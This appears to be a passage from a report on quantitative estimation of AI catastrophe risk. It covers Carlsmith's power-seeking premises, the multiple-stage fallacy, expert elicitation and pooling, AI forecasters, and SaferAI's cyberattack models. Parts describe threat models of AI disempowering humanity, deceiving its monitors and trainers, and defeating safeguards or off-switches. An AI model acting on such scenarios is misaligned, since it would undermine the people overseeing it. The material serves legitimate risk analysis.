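Analysts are rarely sure of any of these numbers, so they often give each step a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value from each step's range, calculates the result from those values, and repeats this thousands of times. Sorting the results shows the middle value and how widely the others spread around it.

Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each probability in route A is within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the simulated answers lie between about 0.5% and 2%, because a high guess for one step often cancels a low guess for another. If the errors all move together, for example because the analyst was too optimistic about every step, they don't cancel, and the range widens to between 0.3% and 3.4%.

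Many simulations draw each value independently because that is simplest to program. Running a million trials instead of a thousand then summarizes the analyst's assumptions more precisely, but adds no information about the world.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying probabilities came from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), which he made public in 2021, covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what power would let them do. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

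Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, to assess the same premises. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
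| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Building systems that would not seek power against human wishes is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
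| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying his overall estimate had risen above 10%. This doubled his estimate within about a year. The change was well within the range he had described, but a regulator could hardly enforce a 5% limit using estimates that vary this much.

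Breaking the scenario into steps does help to locate disagreements. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. Their main disagreement was therefore about whether people would contain the damage, rather than whether powerful AI was coming. Carlsmith also considered the last premise largely a matter of ethics, on which a good forecasting record is not much help.

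The superforecasters estimated a 1% probability that all six premises were true, which is five times the product of their separate answers. Part of the gap may arise because the table multiplies the median answer to each question, and the result need not match any individual's view. There is also a well-known argument that multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps gives an answer that is too low.

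### The multiple-stage fallacy

The main example in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump passed the first four. By Silver's figures, he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

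Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, thinks people make three mistakes when they multiply the probabilities of a scenario's stages. They judge later stages by what they believe today, without considering how much their views would change if the earlier stages had happened. They forget that other routes may lead to the same result. And they avoid very high probabilities for fear of seeming overconfident, so each added stage lowers the estimate too much. If someone assigns 80% to each of ten stages that are all nearly certain, the estimate comes to only 11%.

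The first mistake can be very large. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the contest, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing any given stage, and multiplying six of those chances gives 1.6%. The true chance of passing all six is 27%, because a candidate who passes the early stages is almost certainly strong. This is another common-cause problem, with the candidate's strength playing the role of the shared language model. Likewise, if an AI system has already defeated two safeguards, the system is probably unusually capable or the safeguards are unusually poor.

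Jeff Kaufman wrote *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* in response to Yudkowsky, who had called one of his estimates "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. He replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and knew of no serious alternative route. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he thought the method was good in general, since businesses routinely predict sales by multiplying the share of customers who continue at each stage, and do much better than by guessing the total. However, those businesses have measured the rate at each stage, which nobody has done for an AI takeover.

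A later article, *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, criticizes Silver more cautiously. Trump's nomination surprised many people, so a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. Silver's more likely error was assuming that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage.

Carlsmith knew of the objection when he wrote his report. He redid the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was used to thinking with the original six. His stronger reply was that shortening the list can hide necessary steps, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He also described his figure as a lower bound for catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

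The result also depends on which events the analyst chooses to multiply. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the report treats the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state may also take many steps, and multiplying their probabilities would make safety look improbable. According to *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, listing alternative routes to an outcome biases the estimate upward. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. An analyst can therefore lower the estimate by adding steps or raise it by adding routes, even when each individual probability looks reasonable.

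### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

Experiments give some support to splitting an estimate into parts, but mostly for questions unlike those in AI risk scenarios. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some guessed the total directly, and others estimated several parts that the experimenters then multiplied. Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six very large, unfamiliar numbers. The typical direct guess about car accidents was wrong by a factor of 93, and the typical split guess by a factor of less than 2. But splitting worsened the estimates for three of the four smaller numbers. For yearly immigration from Argentina, it increased the error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

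MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting an estimate helps when people have little feel for the whole but know something about the parts. They also warned that errors in the same direction multiply, so two estimates that are each 20% too high give a result that is 44% too high. People have little feel for a one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe, but it is unclear whether anyone has a better feel for the probabilities of the steps leading to it.

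Other results are mixed. *Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) reports an experiment in which splitting estimates made no significant difference to accuracy or to how well people judged their own uncertainty. However, direct estimates tended to be too low, while split estimates tended to be too high.

Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested probabilities instead of quantities, and found a benefit. Their participants, who were business students, answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Some first considered a related event C, and estimated how likely the answer E was with and without it. The experimenters combined the estimates with the standard formula:

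P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

This gave more consistent and more accurate probabilities than asking for them directly. The same formula gave the 1.1% figure for the three safeguards, with the shared failure as C. Because the formula averages two cases, random errors partly cancel. In a chain of six multiplied steps, by contrast, an estimate that is half what it should be halves the final answer. So the experiment supports asking people about common causes more than using long chains.

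*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a short review, reports that almost nobody has directly tested multiplying the probabilities of steps to forecast yes-or-no events. It proposes a test in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts, some of them step by step, in less than six hours. The test would mostly cover ordinary events, because testing one-in-a-thousand forecasts takes thousands of questions.

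AI forecasters seem to benefit from breaking a question down. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI systems answer subquestions before forecasting real events. This lowered their Brier score, a measure of error, from 0.141 to 0.132. The systems used the answers as extra information for an overall forecast rather than multiplying them together.

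Choosing the steps is another source of error. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree about. For 59 basketball games and 15 other events, the predictions matched the actual disagreements less well than a random shuffle would have. Before one game, a model said free throws might decide the result, but its forecasts differed over how often one team had made its opponents lose the ball. A company that asked a model to divide a risk scenario into its most important steps might therefore get a plausible list of the wrong steps. However, the experiment measured what changed the models' forecasts, not what decided the games.

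People are also poor at noticing which branches are missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, found that people were quite insensitive to what an experimenter had left out of a tree, and that they considered a branch more important when it was split in two. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, removed branches and found that people did not move all of the lost probability into the "all other" category. An analyst who shows experts a finished tree therefore influences their answers.

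### Asking for the total instead

Splitting a scenario into steps can be unreliable, so an analyst could instead show experts a new model and ask how much damage it will do. Murray and colleagues argue that narrow questions are easier to answer, show which steps matter most, and can match the narrow skills that AI tests measure. But they add that an expert who estimates whether a government's hackers will get into a network can draw on every case they know, including methods that no diagram would list. If several experts estimate smaller steps, each may imagine a different attack, and their combined estimate may not match any attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step, and leave a step whole if good data exist for its outcome but not for the ways of reaching it.

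In an online discussion of SaferAI's method, one reader suspected that experts would estimate the damage better if asked about it directly, because they would allow for things the model leaves out. For example, attackers will try far more often if an attack proves profitable, and companies will spend more on defence once they start losing money. Either effect could change the total more than any single step in the chain.

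SaferAI's researchers accepted that their model treats its parts as independent and defences as fixed. They replied that experts had found narrow questions easier and agreed on them more readily, and they cited older research, including the study by Kleinmuntz and colleagues. The reader did not think this agreement was a good sign, arguing that experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree about the model, and that using a model chosen by the organisers would hide this. The researchers thought some of the disagreement might come from experts picturing different scenarios. They said they would like to collect estimates of the steps as well as direct estimates of the total, and use the direct estimates to check the model, but had lacked the time and money.

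Collecting both estimates also seems best for a regulator, because neither has a track record and a large gap between them shows that something needs explaining. An analyst who had only one of the superforecasters' figures, 1% or 0.2%, would not have known about the gap.

### A bowtie for loss of control

A June 2026 preprint shows what can happen when a sophisticated method has weak inputs. It uses a bowtie diagram centered on humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070. On the left are six threats, including deceptive AI and sabotaged off-switches, each with two or three barriers. On the right are six consequences, from collapsing infrastructure to human extinction. After 1,000 rounds, a Monte Carlo simulation gave a 12.8% chance of losing control, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

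They took the inputs from published sources, few of which had measured anything similar. They assumed that sandboxing, or running an AI in a sealed environment, had a 60% chance of failing. One source was an account of a role-playing game in which a person pretending to be an AI tried to talk a human guard into letting it out. To support a 45% failure rate for alignment techniques, they cited Carlsmith's 40% for his third premise, which compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system. For many other barriers, they note that no source gave the figure and that they inferred it.

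The probabilities of individual threats came partly from surveys about human extinction from AI, which were already estimates of the final answer. The paper then reported that its result agreed with expert estimates. That agreement was close to guaranteed, so it does little to confirm the model.

The interval is narrow because the simulation assumed the inputs were independent. It drew each one separately, so high and low values cancelled out. Setting every input to the bottom of its range gives about 4%, and setting every input to the top gives about 30%. The paper's own sensitivity test should have raised doubts about the interval, since changing only the starting probabilities of the six threats moved the result between 8.2% and 17.9%, well outside the reported interval.

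They also assumed that the barriers fail independently, and acknowledged that this might understate the risk. The gap could be large. If the weaker barriers on each path failed whenever the strongest one did, the same inputs and method of adding the paths would give about 38%. Barriers could plausibly fail together, because an AI capable of deceiving its monitors might also have deceived the people who trained it.

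The severity result contains a plainer mistake. The paper reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if control is lost, and takes this as a sign that the barriers on the right would usually limit the damage. But the formula had already multiplied the score by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that step, the paper's central values give a score of about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can happen together. The low score therefore mostly reflects the estimate that control probably won't be lost, and is not evidence that the damage would be small if it were. Outsiders can find this error because the paper includes every input and formula, whereas they couldn't check an expert's unexplained guess of 13% in this way.

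## Getting probabilities from experts and from AI models

When a step in a risk scenario has no track record, someone has to estimate its probability. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting such estimates from people. Much of the structure is meant to prevent ordinary mistakes, such as two experts unknowingly answering different questions.

### Writing a question with only one meaning

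Suppose the supermarket asks its managers how likely the ordering assistant is to cause serious waste. Two managers could expect exactly the same thing to happen and still answer 2% and 60%, because one is picturing a warehouse of rotting fruit and the other a few crates of bananas. A better question specifies the event, the dates, the threshold and the conditions:

*Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will the company throw away more than $10 million of fresh food because of orders the assistant placed, assuming the automatic check stays in use?*

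The last clause is a condition. Asking the question again without the automatic check would show how much difference the managers think the check makes. Analysts can estimate uplift the same way, by asking how likely a harm is with and without some AI capability.

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, also recommend asking for frequencies where possible, such as "in how many of 1,000 such companies?", because people misread them less often than percentages. They advise against showing experts background data before their first answers, since people's estimates drift towards any number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. They also suggest asking no more than 15 to 20 questions a day, because experts get tired.

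### The IDEA protocol

Many elicitations use some version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own, often over several rounds. The IDEA protocol is a shorter version with a real conversation in the middle. It grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions, and researchers later tested it in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. It has four stages:

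1. *Investigate.* Each expert researches the question and gives a private estimate.
2. *Discuss.* A facilitator shows the group all the estimates, and the experts compare evidence and check that they understood the question in the same way. They don't have to agree.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert gives a second private estimate.
4. *Aggregate.* An analyst combines the second estimates with a formula.

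When the answer is a quantity, the question has four parts. Suppose the supermarket wants to know how many of the next 1,000 changes in suppliers' packaging the assistant will misread. The facilitator asks each expert for:

- the lowest plausible number (say 5)
- the highest plausible number (60)
- a best guess (20)
- how confident the expert is that the true number lies between the lowest and the highest (80%)

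Asking for the extremes before the best guess makes experts think about what could make the number very low or very high. Experts who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. Their confidence that the range contains the true value should be at least 50%, because a lower figure would mean that they expect the value to fall outside the range.

For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth part, because people struggle to say how confident they are in their own degree of belief. The experts still give a lowest and a highest probability, but their meaning is less clear. If someone says the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.1% and 3%, no later event can show that the range was wrong. The range may still be useful if it makes the expert think harder about the best guess, but there is little evidence that it does.

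### Calibration and Cooke's method

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. Of all the events to which the forecaster gives an 80% chance, about four in five should happen. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, measure this by grouping forecasts that share the same probability:

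calibration error = [n₁(p₁ − s₁)² + n₂(p₂ − s₂)² + …] / N

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to a group of events, *s* is the share of them that happened, *n* is the number of events in the group, and *N* is the total number of events. Suppose a manager gives 50 events an 80% chance and 30 of them happen, then gives another 50 events a 10% chance and five of them happen. The manager was overconfident by 20 percentage points on the first group and exactly right on the second, so the error is (50 × 0.2² + 50 × 0²) / 100 = 0.02.

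A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Analysts also measure informativeness, or how far forecasts are from an uninformative answer. The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

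The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which are test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. The expert answers each question with a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that they see a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. The analyst scores each expert on how closely their results match this pattern and how narrow their ranges are, then multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration is bad enough get no weight.

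IDEA does not require test questions, but analysts can combine the two methods. In *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of how an oyster parasite spreads, 18 experts answered 15 test questions before an IDEA workshop. Two specialists had helped write the test, so they couldn't join the panel.

When experts estimate quantities, giving more weight to those who do better on test questions works better than weighting everyone equally, according to Hanea and colleagues, but the evidence doesn't extend to the probabilities of events. A yes-or-no question gives less information about an expert's accuracy because it shows only whether the event happened, not where the true value fell in the expert's range. Testing experts reliably on events therefore takes many more questions, and few experts have the patience to answer them. There are also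 no past AI catastrophes to test experts on. An analyst could ask about smaller AI incidents instead, but would have to assume that experts who predict those well also predict catastrophes well.

### How pooling changes the answer

Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Their mean is 7% and their median is 1%. Another way to combine them is to convert each probability *p* to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the three odds, take the cube root and convert the result back:

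(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.25)^(1/3) = 0.0136, which is a probability of about 1.3%

This is the geometric mean of odds. Changing one expert's answer shows how differently the methods behave:

| Three estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17.0% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.14% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert. That is reasonable if one of the three is right and nobody knows which, since a one-in-three chance that the risk is 20% is alarming. A single extreme answer can't distort the median, but the median would stay at 1% even if the third expert were certain of disaster. The geometric mean of odds uses every answer, but one very low estimate can reduce it by a factor of ten. With Cooke's method, the result depends on how the experts score on the test. If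 they earned weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in the same order, the answer would be 2.4%.

A regulator with a 2% limit would therefore approve or forbid the same activity depending on the formula, so it should choose the formula before anyone sees the estimates. Hanea and colleagues compared the accuracy of many formulas on three sets of forecasts and found that most performed similarly, and slightly better than the plain mean or median. This result may not apply to AI risk, because experts rarely disagree two-hundredfold on the questions those forecasts covered, such as whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work.

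### Forecasting AI-enabled biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The institute called it the largest study of expert views on how language models might help people use biological weapons. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

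| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from tricking AI models into helping, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove about 90% of the added risk. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers on how AI capabilities would change the risk.

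Most of the panel did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But when the institute and the research group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts had therefore based their 0.3% estimate on a mistaken belief about existing AI, and anyone who quoted it as the current risk would have repeated the mistake.

The experts' estimate for a world in which AI had passed the test, 1.5%, might be too high to replace their overall estimate. When they imagined AI passing so early, they may also have imagined rapid progress in everything else, and some might have lowered their estimates on learning that AI had passed but little else had changed. Even so, the conditional questions made the error easy to see and gave readers a second number to start from. If the institute had asked only for the overall risk, it would have had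 to ask everyone again.

Evidence can also bring experts' estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. After the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk varied noticeably less. This doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate, since people can also converge by copying one another.

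### Two panels that seem to disagree

Two expert surveys from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts on its regular panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10%. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, 72 times the other panel's figure for all AI risks together.

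| | Forecasting Research Institute | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "catastrophe" | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Over 1 million deaths, *or* over $100 billion in losses, *or* comparable harm to things like democracy or privacy |
| Scope | All AI-related catastrophes | Each of 24 kinds of risk separately |
| Period | To 2030 | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Condition | None | No additional safeguards against AI risks |
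| Answer | A probability | 100 points spread over five levels of severity |
| Summary | Median | Mean |

The definitions account for most of the gap. A tenth of humanity is over 800 million people, so the institute's death threshold is more than 800 times higher, and there is no way to reach it through financial losses. Fortunately, the institute also asked its panel about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031:

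0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16%

Multiplying two medians gives only a rough estimate, and the period it covers is a year longer. But changing the definition raised the same panel's estimate roughly 50-fold, from 0.3% to about 16%.

A loss of $100 billion is also more likely than it sounds. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the institute's experts expected $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. If one of Saeri's experts counted losses over the whole five years, US cybercrime alone could pass the threshold, although AI would cause only part of those losses. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year.

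Some disagreement remains. The institute's 16% covers every kind of AI accident or attack, including one that kills only 50 people, yet it is lower than the 21.5% that Saeri's panel gave for a single kind of risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of *any* catastrophe, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5% if the risks overlapped completely and about 90% if they were independent. Saeri's panel was therefore between 1.4 and 6 times as pessimistic about roughly comparable events.

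Part of this comes from what the experts were asked to assume. When Saeri's experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Using means may matter more, because the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. If seven out of ten experts said 5% and the other three said 60%, the mean would be 21.5%, but the median would be 5%.

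The answer format probably raised the estimates too. Someone with no idea how to spread 100 points over five levels might put 20 on each, which gives catastrophe a 20% probability. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand has to enter a tenth of a point. Nobody gave both formats to the same experts, so the size of the effect is unknown. In one survey, though, a change of wording moved the public's median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe between 5% and 1 in 15 million.

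The panels also differed. Saeri's consisted of AI risk specialists who rated only the risks they knew well, and some had volunteered. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey. People who worry about a risk are more likely to study it and to answer questions about it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in an earlier forecasting tournament were more pessimistic than generalists about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. But specialists don't always give the higher number. For the smaller event, the institute's generalist forecasters gave 70% by 2050, slightly more than its experts did.

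The two surveys are therefore mostly compatible. Both panels thought AI could plausibly do $100 billion of damage within about five years, and the institute's experts thought it very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity in that time. These two kinds of harm are easily confused. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions", without mentioning the $100 billion alternative in that sentence. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. That may be true of a million deaths, but a regulator might not apply the same limit to a financial loss.

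### AI models as forecasters

Panels are slow and expensive, which is one reason to try AI models instead. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models estimate catastrophic risks. It started with GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, chosen for their scores on an index of general AI capability. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation, according to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard shows the median. The cyberattack study in the next section also uses simulated experts.

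At launch, the models' median probability that AI would cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The institute's human experts had given 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The four models' estimates are less independent than four people's would be, because the models were trained on much of the same text and may find the same published forecasts when they search.

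The case for taking AI models' probabilities seriously is that the models have become very good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

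Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, objected in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human scores date from 2024 and come from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. It also suspects that the best systems partly copy prediction markets. Dominus (2026), an independent analysis, supports a narrower version of that worry. It calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market prices they were given, although this group includes the superforecasters.

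A contest with up-to-date human forecasts gave much the same result as ForecastBench. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus in summer 2026 by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. So the best AI systems are about as good as the best people at forecasting ordinary questions that resolve within months.

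### Why short-run skill may not carry over

A good record on ordinary questions is little evidence that a forecaster can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. Suppose one forecaster gives 100 unlikely disasters a 0.1% chance each, another gives them 1%, and none happens. Both get a nearly perfect Brier score. If the second forecaster were right and the disasters were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none of them, so the result only slightly favours the first. If one disaster did happen, it would cancel the Brier score lead the first forecaster had gained from about 180 questions where nothing happened. Some critics conclude that such probabilities mean little, an objection discussed in a later section.

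The best direct evidence comes from the tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022 with 169 specialists and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and their beliefs about long-run catastrophes, so a good record didn't show whose view of extinction to trust. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. That rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would also do well on questions about AI catastrophe until one occurred.

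Forecasters have also been consistently wrong about AI itself. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year. It solved one in November. Misjudging the speed of AI progress distorts estimates of risk. The institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

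Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved since, but nobody has measured by how much. Uplift is even harder to forecast, because it depends on what AI *causes*, and a condition can accompany a harm without causing it. To measure how well AI forecasters judge causes, the institute's researchers are using a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

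AIRO already relies on conditional forecasts. When a model's forecast was conditioned on AI capabilities growing faster over the next six months than it had predicted, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. The capability predictions can soon be checked, since the models' median forecast for the top score on the capability index on 10 March 2027 was 176. If the actual score is much higher, the models will have underestimated AI progress again, but that won't show whether 1.42 was the right adjustment.

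## A worked study of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025 SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, one of the first attempts to take AI risks through every step from listing scenarios to estimating the total damage in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) estimates the yearly damage from each kind of attack in three situations: without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with AI that could solve every task in two standard tests.

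SaferAI had tried out the central idea on a single step in March 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes this pilot, in which cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to produce working malicious software. The organisers told them the chance was 25% without AI. Their estimates were 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest test tasks. The experts disagreed widely, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. The workshop lasted two hours and only seven experts answered everything, so it mainly showed that experts could answer such questions at all.

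### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

For the full study, the team described each attack by its attacker, target and method. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations in their methodology paper, which is consistent with five levels of attacker, seven types of attack and the 16 sectors that the US government lists as critical infrastructure.

The team then shortened the list with the help of four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking a power grid. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help the attackers noticeably.

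| Scenario | Attackers | Estimated damage with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | An amateur | Higher (largest increase) |
| Data theft from smaller organisations | One to three people | Higher |
| Stealing login details and selling them | One to three people | Higher |
| Knocking a company's services offline | About ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | About ten professionals | Higher |
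| Ransomware against large firms | About ten professionals | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | A state's hacking unit | Higher |
| Sabotage of a major power company | A state's hacking unit | Higher |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | A leading state's top hacking unit | Lower |

The models therefore showed uplift in seven of the nine scenarios. But the team had chosen scenarios where they expected uplift, so this result is weak evidence of how much AI helps cybercriminals in general.

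### The baseline for small-firm ransomware

Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Counting attackers and attempts separately distinguishes two possible effects of AI, bringing in new criminals and letting existing ones work faster.

Murray and colleagues published the full details of one model, which covers ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. Ransomware groups lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them. In this scenario they also steal data and threaten to publish it.

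Nobody has counted the groups that do this, so the team started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten people, that 80 of those groups attacked firms of this size, and that 32 of the 80 both locked and stole data. About ten of the 32 would get in by the route the scenario assumes. The team's 90% range for this factor was 1 to 40 groups.

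The study uses a figure of 200 attempts a year, based on three estimates. Ten people could probably manage 150, records of past attacks suggested 350, and a guess about how many successes a group needs to stay motivated gave 400.

To succeed, the attackers must get through nine uncertain stages: getting in (60%), running their software (50%), gaining administrator rights (70%), exploring the network (85%), spreading through it (65%), gathering data (90%), staying in contact with their software (90%), removing the data (85%) and locking the files (80%). Multiplying these gives

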